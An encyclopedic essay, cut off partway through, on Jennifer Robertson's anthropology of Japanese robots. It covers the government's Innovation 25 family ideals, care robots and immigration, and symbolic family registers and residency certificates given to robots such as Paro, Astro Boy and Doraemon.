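# Jennifer Robertson on Japanese robots, the family and robot citizenship

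## Who Jennifer Robertson is and how she studies robots

Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan and professor emerita of anthropology and the history of art at the University of Michigan. Since 2007 she has written about Japanese robots, especially the humanlike machines that companies, universities and ministries in Japan have promoted as helpers for the home. In her main work on them, the book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), she argues that the people who plan and build these machines use new technology to preserve an old social order of male-headed households, a conventional division of labour between the sexes, and the idea of Japan as ethnically uniform. She also argues that by granting robots a symbolic civil status, Japanese authorities draw attention to how little standing many human residents have. Officials and engineers see the same robots as a remedy for an ageing society,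 other scholars explain them through religion or psychology, and some philosophers ask whether robots might one day hold rights.

### Career and writings

Robertson spent ten years of her childhood in the suburbs of Tokyo. Her parents, both artists, had moved to Japan in the mid-1950s to study printmaking, she told Tomoko Tamari in a 2010 interview for the website of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*. In 1964 the family had no television, so she watched at the neighbours', and once her parents had a set she became a fan of two cartoons with robot heroes, *Astro Boy* and *Gigantor*. The sociologist Mona Abaza's review of Robertson's book, *Jennifer Robertson, 'Robo Sapiens Japanicus'*, retells this story, which opens the book, and adds that Astro Boy has a robot family, while Gigantor forms a bond with a ten-year-old boy.

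Robertson first planned to become a restorer of Asian art. According to the University of Michigan, she earned a bachelor's degree in the history of art at Cornell in 1975 and a doctorate in anthropology there in 1985. *Native and Newcomer* (1991) is her study of a Tokyo suburb. *Takarazuka* (1998) is about the theatre company of that name, which the businessman Ichizo Kobayashi founded in 1913 and in which women play all the parts, including the male ones. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, Robertson (2016) links the theatre to her work on robots through a comedy the company staged in 1932, in which a robot on public display turns out to be a person in costume.

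Her robot writings began with an article and widened from there:

- 2007: an article in *Critical Asian Studies* analysed Innovation 25, the government's plan for Japanese society in 2025, and the family it imagined.
- 2010: "Gendering Humanoid Robots", in *Body & Society*, dealt with what she calls robo-sexism, the building of conventional gender roles into robots.
- 2014: an article on robots and civil rights also compared Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with those of Osamu Tezuka, the creator of Astro Boy.
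- 2016: *An Oscar for Wakamaru* set humanoid robots beside the actors of Takarazuka and of the all-male Kabuki theatre.
- 2018: *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* drew these themes together.
- 2020: Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, expanded the book's criticism of the "uncanny valley", the conjecture that a nearly human likeness makes people feel eerie.

The book has seven chapters. "Robot Visions" covers the history of robots in Japan. "Innovation as Renovation" and "Families of Future Past" critically examine the family ideals in the government's plan. "Embodiment and Gender" is about the robots' bodies, and "Robot Rights vs. Human Rights" is about who belongs to the Japanese nation. "Cyborg-Ableism beyond the Uncanny (Valley)" covers prosthetics and robot suits, which in Robertson's view uphold one standard of the normal body. The last chapter, "Robot Reality Check", compares the promises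 with what real machines could do.

Robertson became emerita in January 2020 and lives in Seattle. She was a visiting professor in Tokyo in January and February 2023, and *Jennifer Robertson*, a profile by Tokyo College at the University of Tokyo, lists a stay there from 4 October to 30 November that year. Her 2023 lectures moved towards artificial intelligence. She spoke on "Robo-Buddhism" at Sophia University's Institute of Comparative Culture. In *Affective (Kansei) Robotics in Japan* (2023), she discussed how designers reduce gender and emotion to stereotypes so that they can write algorithms for them. *Securitainment* (2023), a lecture that autumn, was about the merging of entertainment and surveillance. Carnegie Mellon University scheduled her talk on gender in robots and AI for 16 February 2024, according to Pennsylvasia's announcement, *Robo-Sexism* (2024). Cambridge University Press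 put *No Place for Robots* online in March 2025, but it is a republication of her 2020 article.

### Robots, households and registers

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudge labour. Karel Čapek and his brother Josef coined it for Karel's play *R.U.R.* (1920), about a factory that mass-produces artificial workers. A Tokyo theatre staged the play in 1924, and the Japanese form *robotto* soon became a household word.

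In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson defines a robot as a combination of technologies (sensors, software, telecommunication tools, actuators, motors, batteries) that can interact with its surroundings under some human programming and supervision, including remote operation. Unlike a clockwork automaton, which repeats a fixed routine, a robot can change the sequence of its actions based on what its sensors register.

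She has narrowed this definition over time. In an essay for The American Interest, *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), she wrote that a robot might work under direct control, partial control or "completely autonomously". The 2018 book, as Abaza quotes it, still includes "or autonomously". By 2020 she had dropped the phrase and wrote that no truly autonomous robots were in service. The change matters for the rest of her writing because a robot housekeeper that needs a supervisor saves a family much less work.

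Robertson distinguishes types of robots by their appearance. Industrial robots mostly look like mechanical arms. A humanoid has a plastic and metal body shaped roughly like a person's, with a head, a trunk and usually arms. An android has silicone skin, and its makers want it to pass as a real person. A female android is called a gynoid.

Two Japanese words are just as important to her argument. The *ie* is the traditional household, headed by a man and continued from one generation to the next. In the model *ie*, a married couple lives with their children and their parents. Blood ties matter less in it than a foreigner might expect. Robertson told Tamari that families historically adopted sons and daughters when their own children seemed unlikely to manage the house well, and she concluded, half-playfully, that an intelligent humanoid could in theory head a household.

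The *koseki* is Japan's family register, the official record of births, marriages and descent. According to a summary by the University of Miami School of Law, it legally confirms Japanese nationality and family relationships that outsiders may need to rely on. Only Japanese nationals can have one, so a family of foreign nationality has none, even if it has lived in Japan for generations. Yet Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, received one in 2010.

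### Fieldwork, documents and plans

Robertson began her research on robots in 2006 and did most of the fieldwork in 2007 and 2008. She talked with roboticists, ministry officials, company managers, academics and consumers. She visited laboratories and robot fairs, and read data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry along with scientific and popular writing in Japanese and English. She also drew on cartoons, plays, films and advertisements going back to the 1920s. She told Daniel White, who interviewed her about the book, that she works by montage, setting different kinds of material side by side until a pattern appears.

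An episode from the 2010 essay shows how Robertson combines interviews with published documents. In autumn 2008 she mentioned to a cabinet-level official that the amateur contest at a Yokohama robot fair had as its theme robots that can fight in outer space. He was surprised, because he had thought the public did not yet know about military uses of robots. Yet the defence ministry's annual White Papers had included a section on robot warfare for a decade. Together, the interview and the White Papers strongly support the claim that Japan had military plans for robots.

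A year later she visited Wabot House, a Waseda University laboratory near a military airbase in Gifu Prefecture. There she found Wakamaru, a yellow humanoid that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had first advertised as a butler and babysitter, being used in satellite-positioning exercises. Her taxi driver had told her about humanoids rolling around on the airbase's tarmac, and the staff looked uncomfortable when she mentioned them. She wondered in print whether those robots came from the laboratory. The lead is a good one, but her evidence for it is only the driver's remark and the staff's apparent discomfort.

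Robertson's evidence is mostly about what people planned, imagined and promised, and much less about daily life with robots. She explains why in *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, a July 2018 essay on the website of the Society for East Asian Anthropology. Most robots were still prototypes, which the public encountered only under controlled conditions in showrooms, shopping malls, science museums and a few closely watched schools, hospitals and nursing homes. Models also went out of date so fast that a book about the newest ones would soon be useless. She therefore studied the family, the institutions and the nation that roboticists, manufacturers and politicians assumed robots would fit into.

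Robertson bases this choice on an argument about money. Robots are expensive, and laboratories depend on the state and on companies to pay for them, so she reasons that the machines end up reflecting their sponsors' priorities. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru* she adds a second cause, which is that roboticists, most of them men, take the social arrangements they grew up with as natural and copy them. She tends to treat the two causes as one, though they have different implications. New sponsors should lead to different robots if sponsorship is the cause, but might not if the roboticists' habits are. Plans and brochures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

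### Hype, and what her method leaves out

Robertson warns both engineers and anthropologists against adding to the excitement about robots. In the 2018 essay, she writes that publicity films typically show robots moving faster than they really do, sometimes at ten to thirty times the original speed, and that editors cut the footage to make the movement look smooth. She names no particular films, so the figure is her own estimate. Other details are easier to verify. When the playwright Oriza Hirata put two Wakamaru robots on stage in 2008, their batteries limited the play to 20 minutes, and an operator sat backstage watching for faults. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike androids stay seated, and their faces follow the expressions of a hidden human operator.

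Wakamaru, a companion robot for the home that Mitsubishi introduced in 2003, illustrates her argument. The company sold a hundred in 2005, at about $14,000 each. From 2007 businesses could rent Wakamaru as a receptionist, and in 2009 Mitsubishi closed most of its robotics division. Laboratories also used the robots for experiments. The cover of Robertson's book shows several of them in a cage at Osaka University in 2014, due to go to a recycling centre. She has since given a Tokyo College lecture, *50 Ways to Kill a Robot*, on how robots "die" and what people do with them afterwards.

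Her American example is Jibo, a small talking household robot that *Time* magazine named one of the best inventions of 2017. By her account to White, the company raised nearly $4 million from the public, never delivered its product and closed the following year. The closure alone supports her point that overselling robots eventually destroys the firms that do it.

Robertson was less guarded at first, and her American Interest essay repeated a market forecast that each Japanese household would probably own at least one robot by 2016. Ten years later she told Amari Huang, in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, that real robots were "rather clunky" and that the successful ones at home were vacuum cleaners, rice cookers, toilets and bathtubs. Daniel Métraux (2019), in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, quotes a similar judgement from her book, that humanoids were a costly industry that offered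 ordinary people very little.

That judgement also points to a gap in her research. She had good reason not to study life with humanoids, which were scarce, but less reason to say little about life with Paro or a robotic bath, which people were already using. In 2010 she told Tamari that her next large project would follow robots in the everyday life of a suburban city, outside laboratories and fairs. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2020), a review from the University of Tokyo, Felix Borthwick counts only two sustained passages of fieldwork in the book: her trial of a robotic exoskeleton and her visit to Wabot House, neither of which took place in a family's home.

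Borthwick also objects that Robertson treats the state as a single actor working from the top down, with Prime Minister Shinzo Abe representing all of it. Riyoko Shibe and Paul Tebble, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, a review for the Japan Society, praise the dissenting Japanese voices she quotes but find that the government still dominates, and that she sometimes generalises about how "the Japanese" see the world. These criticisms are fair, though they weaken some of her claims more than others. A ministry's plans can establish what it wanted from robots, but finding out whether a nurse, a widow or a working mother wanted the same requires watching people with the machines. Later researchers have done more of this. James Wright, whose conversation with Jason Danely appears as *Relatives and Robots*, followed care robots from policy and engineering into use, and Shawn Bender's *Feeling Machines*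 (2025) examines the dealings between the makers and users of care robots.

Three disputes recur in Robertson's work. The first is whether the government's household robots were a practical answer to an ageing and shrinking population, or a way to keep women at home and immigrants out. The second is whether listing robots on the family register is harmless publicity, a step towards legal rights for machines, or an affront to people whom the register excludes. The third is whether religion, psychology or social convention best explains why Japanese robots look as they do and how people respond to them.

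## Robots, the traditional family and immigration

### The government's case

Japan's population began to fall in the mid-2000s. The Government of Japan's *Long-term Strategic Guidelines "Innovation 25"* (2007), which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's first cabinet issued that June, put the peak in 2005 and projected up to 13.5 million fewer people of working age by 2025. In 2005 Japan had 3.3 people aged 15 to 64 for every person aged 65 or over. The cabinet expected only two such people by 2025 and warned that growth would slow unless more women and older people took jobs or productivity rose.

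Robots are one of many remedies in the plan, along with regenerative medicine, telework and fuel cells. The technology roadmap gives about 2025 as the date for household robots that can clean, wash and help with meals and baths. The cabinet also hoped that care robots and new treatments would leave fewer people bedridden and ease the burden on their families. In Robertson's summary, officials were promising a safe, comfortable and convenient way of life.

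The shortage of carers was real and has lasted. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, cite official projections of a gap of about 380,000 care workers by 2025 and 570,000 by 2040. Care work has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese average. It also pays badly. In 2017 care workers earned an average of ¥965 an hour, when the average minimum wage was ¥902.

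The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) still presents machines as an effective answer. METI's *経済産業省における介護テクノロジーの施策動向* (2025), a presentation on care technology, includes a chart of complaints about care work. Short staffing comes first at 52%, followed by low pay for the work at 38.6% and physical strain at 30.6%. A lifting machine can reduce the physical strain on carers and may help a short-staffed team cover a night shift, but it doesn't raise wages.

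The amount of money the state set aside for robots is hard to establish. In The American Interest in 2010, Robertson wrote that Innovation 25 earmarked $26 billion for robot technology over ten years. Her footnote on the plan cites her own 2007 article and a popular book by Shin Nakayama, *Robots Will Rescue Japan*, but no budget document. The plan's passage on funding the roadmap promises research money in line with the government's general science and technology plan but gives no sum. The roadmap also covers cancer treatment and supercomputers. The $26 billion figure is therefore weak evidence of how far the state preferred robots to other remedies.

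### The Inobe family

Robertson's criticism starts from an illustrated account, published with Innovation 25, of a day in the life of the Inobes, a fictional family of 2025. Their surname is short for *inobēshon*, "innovation". The account also came out as a graphic book in 2007. As in the model *ie*, a married couple lives with their children and parents. The family owns many robots, from smart appliances to a humanoid housekeeper called Inobe-kun. According to the blog Animation Studies, the housekeeper's main job appears to be helping the mother with chores and care.

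In her 2018 essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson examines the assumptions behind this household. Robots take over housework, childcare and the care of the old, tasks for which Japanese women are no longer willing to give up their careers. The wife can then stay at home and keep her job by telecommuting. Robertson sees an unstated bet that robot maids, nannies and nurses would make marriage more attractive to women, push the number of children per woman above 1.3, and persuade wives to share a home with the older generation, which would leave the old family roles in place.

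Métraux quotes a passage of the book in which Robertson writes that the plan should therefore have been called "Renovation 25". Her general term for this is "retro-tech", which Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, explains as advanced technology in the service of traditionalism. Shibe and Tebble add that Robertson found similarities between the plan and wartime right-wing propaganda.

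The policy text fits this reading less well than the story does, because a government that simply wanted wives out of the labour market would have had no reason to write parts of it. The cabinet counted a rise in the number of working women among the economic benefits of innovation. It wrote of "both men and women" raising families, and it expected home robots to give each person time for local activities and self-development. In its interim report, the Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007) had already called for job opportunities without discrimination by gender or age.

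But the same text recommends telework as a way to work at home while looking after children, and in the story the wife is the one at home. Robertson's claim is most convincing in a narrower form, which is that the planners wanted women to do paid work and imagined this happening without any change in who was responsible for the home.

Robertson cites the New Japan Women's Association's list of causes of the low birth rate: the cost of educating children, too little public childcare, long hours with unpaid overtime, and the replacement of regular employees by "just-in-time workers". She also cites the sociologist Masahiro Yamada, who found that women who leave their parents' home to marry are likely to lose two thirds of their disposable income. A robot nanny, if one could be built, might replace a nursery, but it would not cover school fees or shorten a husband's working hours. Shibe and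 Tebble highlight her point that the administration backed humanoid robots while neglecting the nurseries that would have let mothers go out to work.

Reviewers have mostly accepted this part of the book. Mateja Kovacic, who also studies the politics of Japanese robots, thinks it firmly demonstrates that the robots revive older, imperial models of family and society. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a cartoon and a set of policy papers. Robertson reads them well, and they show what officials liked to imagine, but establishing a revival would require evidence of how families live.

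### From the home to the workplace

Abe left office in 2007 and returned in 2012. By Robertson's account, he then renamed the plan Innovation Japan, with no end date, and later Society 5.0, an "ultra-smart" society in which the internet would connect all things. He also wanted a robot Olympics alongside the 2020 Tokyo Games. The forecasts made for 2016 and 2025 remain the better test of the plan, because without a deadline it can't be shown to have failed.

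In the 2010 essay, Robertson repeated a 2006 forecast by the market research firm Seed Planning that Japan's household robot market would top 18.6 million units in 2016. Most robots were still at the prototype stage in 2018, so the forecast was plainly wrong for humanoids. It could be nearly right only if it counted vacuum cleaners. Officials were no more cautious in 2009, when they expected a domestic robot market of about ¥6.2 trillion in 2025, including ¥4.2 trillion for day care and nursing (The Japan Times, 2009).

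Robot housekeepers are still far off, though the 2007 roadmap called for robots to be helping people in the bath by about now. Shigeki Sugano of Waseda University, whom Robertson quoted in 2010, predicted that companion robots would be the next big industry after cars and computers. His current state-funded project aims to give each person one smart robot for life. According to JST's *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット*, the project's progress report for the years up to fiscal 2024, existing robot hardware is too hard and heavy to be inherently safe for housework, nursing or other close work with people. Sugano's team is therefore developing soft joints and skin.

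The robots that did move into Japanese homes do little or no housework. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis based on fieldwork in 2025, describes owners of companion robots such as Sony's dog Aibo and LOVOT, a small creature designed purely for emotional connection. One owner, an elderly man in Tokyo, lives with his wife and a LOVOT called Sakura. He got it during the isolation of the Covid years and now says he could not live without it.

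Robertson was right that people would take robots into the family. But this family is an old couple whose children have left, and the robot is there for them to look after. Gray also objects that scholars like Robertson have treated what roboticists say about culture mainly as rhetoric to criticize, when it also guides what they build. The objection is reasonable, but it does not make the forecasts right.

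Sanae Takaichi, who wrote the preface to the Innovation 25 interim report as minister for innovation, later became prime minister. Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reports that her cabinet's growth council has made AI robots a priority for investment. By July 2026 the government had a new strategy for 10 million AI robots by 2040. Ticong (2026), in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, quotes the industry minister promising to promote their use vigorously.

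The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's policy package, *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, sets targets for 18 fields, and the first it lists are inspection, carrying, cleaning, loading, handling and welding. Hospitals are trying humanoids too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, describes a wheeled one on trial in Nagoya that carried dishes on a tray. The hope that machines will make up for missing workers has persisted since 2007, but these are mostly workplace jobs, and explaining why robots would do them doesn't require a theory of the patriarchal household.

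### Robots in care homes

Care homes offer a better test than private homes, because many of them have had robots for years. Vogt and Koenig visited facilities and interviewed managers in 2019, and found that care homes were adopting robots and information technology only reluctantly. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports that 17.6% of nursing homes had some type of robot in 2016, a share that later rose to 26%.

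"Any type" covers the health ministry's ten categories of care robot, which include monitoring systems and medication aids as well as machines that lift people. Sensors are the most widely used. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), 66.7% of residential facilities use a bed sensor every day, while 9.1% use a transfer aid, which helps move someone from bed to wheelchair, although transfer aids get larger subsidies. The bed sensors, which sit under the mattress and alert night staff when someone has got up, have little in common with Inobe-kun.

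Eggleston and colleagues studied whether such machines replace people, using data from about 860 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because a growing home may buy robots and hire staff at the same time. They therefore used differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidise. The subsidy typically covered half the price, up to ¥100,000 per robot. If homes in prefectures with more planned subsidies adopted more robots, and differed in no other relevant way, any difference in staffing should come from the robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had looked similar before the subsidies began.

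Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) reports that adoption raised the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%, and that homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff. These effects are large given how small the subsidies were, and the estimates hold only if the prefectures were alike in ways the researchers could not observe. But in an earlier study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) followed individual homes over time and also found that employment and retention rose with robot use, most of all for monitoring robots.

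The findings go against the idea that robots simply replace human carers, but they give Robertson some support on another point. In 2010 she listed the spread of insecure work among the causes of the low birth rate, and all the extra jobs in the 2026 study went to staff on flexible, often part-time contracts. The researchers suggest that flexible hours may relieve stress. Both views may be right, since a part-time contract can suit a carer with children and still pay too little to support them.

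### Robots or immigrants

Robertson's most disputable claim is that Japanese politicians preferred robots made in Japan to large-scale immigration. In her 2010 essay, she cites an estimate from 1995 that Japan would need more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force at 87.2 million. Politicians discouraged immigration on anything like that scale. Robots bring no foreign customs and, unlike workers from elsewhere in East Asia, no memories of the war. Keeping the number of foreigners low also protects the belief that Japan is ethnically uniform, which she calls a myth because the country is home to Ainu, Okinawans and long-settled Koreans and Chinese, among others.

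She also explains the history of this preference. She told Huang that Japan used forced labour from China and Korea before and during the Second World War, and afterwards chose to automate its factories rather than bring in guest workers. She calls this "automation over replacement migration". Her account is plausible for the car industry.

For eldercare she relies on her own conversations with officials, engineers and consumers, on an interview in which Sugano recalled fierce opposition to trade agreements that would have "imported" foreign labour, and on METI survey data showing that elderly Japanese wanted their own children as carers first, robots second and foreigners last. The survey would be the most direct evidence, but it is hard to assess because her footnote gives neither the question nor the number of people who answered. The footnote cites an *Economist* article from December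 2005, a Japanese book on humanoids and a chapter on trade policy, so the ranking is best treated as second-hand.

Innovation 25 appears open to immigration. In its picture of 2025, the number of foreign nationals is rising dramatically, they work alongside Japanese colleagues, and living with people of other nationalities is an ordinary part of life. The interim report even called for a "Second Opening of Japan to the World". However, the proposed measure on admission concerned "world class highly-skilled" workers. A government can invite foreign scientists and still be reluctant to admit foreign carers, so this evidence limits Robertson's thesis without refuting it.

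Japan's later policies count more heavily against Robertson's argument. Economic partnership agreements opened a route for nurses and carers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, and in 2019 the government added a Specified Skilled Worker visa that covers care work. Japan's Cabinet Office, in a research plan for robotics under Society 5.0, mentions employing foreign workers in its opening discussion of the ageing society. Eggleston and colleagues note, however, that a substantial share of the migrant nurses who passed the national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left Japan because of the language, the workplace culture and the demanding conditions. Japan has thus been recruiting foreign carers while subsidising robots, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of using robots to avoid immigration.

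Robertson's explanation of the motive is harder to test. METI's job is to promote industry, so it had a good reason to back robots whatever it thought of foreigners. In the 2009 Japan Times report, officials hoped that robots would bring growth and that Japanese safety standards would be adopted worldwide. Robertson also describes this commercial ambition, but she does not separate its influence from that of ethnic nationalism. To do so, she would need cases in which officials turned down foreign carers and gave robots as the reason. The reviews by Kovacic, Métraux and Wenger do not address this question.

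Opinion surveys show that many Japanese people are willing to have robots care for them. *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers* reports that in a survey by the care company Orix Living, 13.1% of respondents said they would like robot care and another 71.2% would accept it if someone recommended it. The survey was online and had 1,238 respondents aged 40 or above, according to Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Over 80% of Japanese positive about robotic nursing care*. Orix Living attributed the result to the psychological burden people feel when others look after them. If so, the METI ranking may partly reflect embarrassment at being washed by a stranger of any nationality. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports a similar willingness to use robots in home care, as long as people believe that the robots benefit society.

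*Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the abstract of the most careful of these surveys, which asked 4,314 people aged 55 to 75 to choose between two nursing homes. The homes differed only in that one used robots and information technology for a substantial share of one kind of care, while people did everything else. The researchers picked that kind of care at random from communication, monitoring and help with moving. Respondents chose the home with the technology 65% of the time and were willing to pay, on average, 8% above the typical fee for it. They liked machines best for help with moving and least for communication, which is what makers of companion robots mostly sell.

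Respondents chose between machines and human carers in general. The abstract doesn't give the carers' nationality, so the result cannot show whether a 70-year-old in Osaka would prefer a robot to a nurse from Manila. A survey could test this by varying where the human carers come from, just as this one varied what the robots do.

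## Robots on the family register and the debate on robot rights

### Paro's family register

Robertson compares robots with foreigners most directly when discussing official documents. The *koseki* (family register) that the robot seal Paro received in 2010 listed its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father and, according to McCoy (2016) in *Research: UAA's Cyber-Ethics Conference brings robots home*, gave its date of birth as 7 November 2010. Shibata and Robertson both gave keynote talks at a conference in Anchorage in February 2016, where Robertson told the audience that having a Japanese father entitled Paro to a register, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship".

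McCoy says "the government" issued the document but names no office. As Jones (2019) explains in *The Robot Koseki*, a law article that proposes a register for robots, family registers come under the justice ministry, but municipalities run them day to day. A genuine entry for Paro would therefore have come from a city or town hall.

The document can't have had legal force, whoever issued it. The Family Register Act provides registers for married couples, single people and people with a foreign spouse, along with any children they have. Officials can enter only the family relationships that the Civil Code recognises, and these don't include the relationship between an inventor and a machine. Registrars are strict even when registering children. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld an office's refusal to register a child whose parents would not tick the box for birth in or out of wedlock.

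In her 2018 essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson called a *koseki* "irrefutable proof" of citizenship and, two sentences later, called Paro's "gimmicky". These descriptions can both be right only if Paro's *koseki* copies the format of a valid register without proving nationality.

Robertson also concludes that the way humans and robots bond matters more than the difference between them, and that the *ie* shapes this bond. Paro's register is some evidence for that, since it gives the robot a father when an owner or a manufacturer would have been enough. But it is a single case, and the modern register is a poor guide to the *ie*. Jones notes that reforms during the post-war occupation abolished the legal head of household and limited each register to two generations. The old pattern survives mainly in surnames, with the wife taking her husband's in 98% of marriages.

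### Certificates for Astro Boy and Doraemon

The special residency certificates are better documented. Niiza, a city near Tokyo where Tezuka Productions has its animation studio, issued one to Astro Boy on 7 April 2003, his date of birth in Osamu Tezuka's comic. Alexander (2003) reported in *Astro Boy A Japanese Citizen?* that the certificate would carry his picture and the studio's address, and list the fictional Professor Ochanomizu as head of the household. Niiza still presents Astro Boy in its brochure as a citizen who attends local festivals and supports the city with his 100,000 horsepower.

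Kawasaki did the same in September 2012 for Doraemon, a robot cat from the future, a hundred years before his supposed birth. According to the news report *Robot cat Doraemon receives residency in Japan city*, the mayor said Doraemon had always been a resident because he was "created and born" in Kawasaki. Fans downloaded 90,000 copies of the certificate in a week. The certificate came first with 1,309 votes, ahead of a new planetarium, in Kawasaki City's *平成24(2012)年川崎市10大ニュース投票結果* (2012), the results of a public vote on the year's local news.

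A residency document that anyone can download is a souvenir that gives its holder no vote and no claim on the city. The cities said openly that they were celebrating a studio, a museum and a popular character. But foreign residents, who paid taxes to the same cities, could not get a real certificate, and some objected to the novelty ones. *Hokkaido Kushiro gives special Residency Certificate to sea otter*, a post on the blog of Debito Arudou, a naturalised citizen and human rights activist whom Robertson cites, calls the trend "eye-blinkingly ludicrous". By then, a seal in Yokohama and several cartoon characters also had certificates.

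### What foreign residents can and cannot have

Until 9 July 2012, a Japanese woman and her foreign husband living at the same address needed two different kinds of certificate, because the state recorded foreigners in a separate system. According to a notice from Shizuoka City, foreigners now have the same resident record as Japanese people, and one certificate covers everyone in the household.

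The reform came two months before Doraemon's certificate and two years before Robertson's main article on the subject, so it had already removed the simplest version of the complaint, that a cartoon robot could have a resident record and a foreign neighbour could not. The resident record also matters in practice. *Household Registration and Suffrage in Post World War II Japan* (2018) explains that Japanese people without a *koseki* can vote only if they have a resident record. Jones observes that regulations increasingly depend on this record rather than the *koseki*.

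But the *koseki* itself is still closed to foreigners, who appear only in marginal notes on a Japanese spouse's or child's register. Robertson's example in Anchorage was a young Korean man who had married into a Japanese family. McCoy's article overstates the exclusion by adding that the foreign-born "cannot become citizens". They can naturalise if they give up their other nationality. According to Robertson's 2014 article, about a third of the roughly 900,000 Koreans who came to Japan in the colonial period, or descend from those who did, have naturalised.

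The history of these Korean families is the best evidence for Robertson's view that the register has been used to exclude people. Koreans were Japanese subjects while Korea was a colony, but the empire kept them on Korean registers and gave them fewer political rights. When the San Francisco peace treaty took effect in 1952, the justice ministry declared that everyone on a Korean or Taiwanese register had lost Japanese nationality. Jones points out that this included ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean families, while Koreans who had married into Japanese families kept their nationality. Krogness coined the title phrase of *Jus Koseki*, "the right of registered household membership", for the principle that registration itself confers rights. Since nationality passes from parent to child regardless of birthplace, a Korean family can live in Japan for four generations and remain foreign.

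Nationality has material consequences. Robertson cites a July 2014 Supreme Court ruling against an elderly Chinese woman, a permanent resident born in Japan, who had claimed public assistance. The court held that only Japanese nationals have a legal right to it, although municipalities may still pay it to foreigners at their discretion.

### Robertson's argument about human and robot rights

In her 2014 article Robertson brings these strands together in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

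1. Japan's population is shrinking and ageing, and the country is counting on robots to revive the economy and preserve its supposed ethnic uniformity.
2. Surveys suggest that Japanese people are more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers.
3. Some roboticists and politicians increasingly support giving robots citizenship.
4. The state has a poor record on human rights, especially those of ethnic minorities and of foreigners whose families have lived in Japan for generations.
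5. Robots might therefore acquire civil status before some human beings do, which raises the question of what citizenship and human rights are.

The history of the registers and the welfare ruling support her charge about human rights. She also cites a draft constitution by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party that describes human rights as something "entitled by the State". The claim that support for robot citizenship is growing is much weaker. Paro's register and the cartoon certificates are publicity, and they don't show that any politician wanted to change the law, as a bill to amend the Nationality Act would.

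Inferring citizenship from a document also reverses the legal order. A child is Japanese because a parent is, and the register then records the fact. Jones cites an estimate that about 3,000 children born in Japan each year go unregistered, and those with a Japanese parent are generally still Japanese. The 1952 directive is the best counterexample, because there the register did decide who was Japanese. But the ministry was choosing among human beings who already held Japanese nationality. To make Paro a citizen, the state would first have to decide that a machine can be someone's child, or a legal person at all.

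The argument therefore works better as a criticism of the state's priorities than as a forecast. It shows officials being playful with robots about a status they guard closely from people, but it doesn't show robots overtaking anyone. McCoy writes that many in the Anchorage audience were unsettled by the idea of "a machine having more rights than a human being", but they inferred this themselves. Robertson's quoted remark was about a route to citizenship, and Paro had no rights.

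### Asimov's laws, Tezuka's laws and national styles of ethics

Robertson also compares the rules that people in different countries have imagined for robots. Asimov's three laws, from a 1942 short story, require a robot to protect people from injury, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. In 1985 he added a higher law, to protect humanity as a whole. The laws would apply in the same way to any robot and any human, and they do not mention families or countries.

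Tezuka's ten laws, written for the world of Astro Boy, also require robots to serve people and forbid them to injure or kill anyone, but the other rules are much more domestic. Robots must call the person who made them "father". They may make anything except money, may not go abroad without permission, and may not switch between male and female roles. Robertson reads the laws as rules for fitting robots into Japanese society and the family. Paro's register follows this pattern by listing its inventor as father, and Astro Boy's certificate does so by listing a professor as head of household. In the comic, a roboticist builds Astro Boy to replace his dead son, then rejects him because he will never grow up. A kindly scientist adopts Astro Boy and builds him a robot family.

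Robertson's comparison of the two sets of laws shows that Tezuka's address a robot's place in a household, which Asimov's do not. But Tezuka's laws grant robots no rights. Their rules on travel and identity resemble the conditions on a foreigner's visa more than a bill of rights, so they are weak evidence that Japanese culture is readier to treat robots as citizens.

Robertson extends the contrast to academic ethics. She writes that much of the European and American literature looks for the psychological criteria that would make a robot an independent, self-aware agent. It assumes a self that is singular, rational and self-contained, whereas in Japan the self is partly porous and depends on relationships. The South Korean government took another approach, announcing in 2007 that it would draft a robot ethics charter for makers and users, intended to stop people abusing robots and vice versa.

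These national contrasts are easy to exaggerate, and Robertson gives some of the reasons. She notes that psychological anthropologists increasingly find relational selves in other cultures too. At a 2012 robotics conference in Osaka, she heard several Asian roboticists say they were reluctant to enter a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because of its military purpose. But Japanese engineers formerly at the University of Tokyo built the leading robot in the 2013 round.

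### Sophia and Shibuya Mirai

In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. *The Perception of Humanoid Robots for Domestic Use in Saudi Arabia* (2018) says Saudi Arabia was the first country to give a robot citizenship, and notes that the country has a strict citizenship policy and that about 99.6% of its domestic workers come from abroad. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes Sophia's citizenship as honorary.

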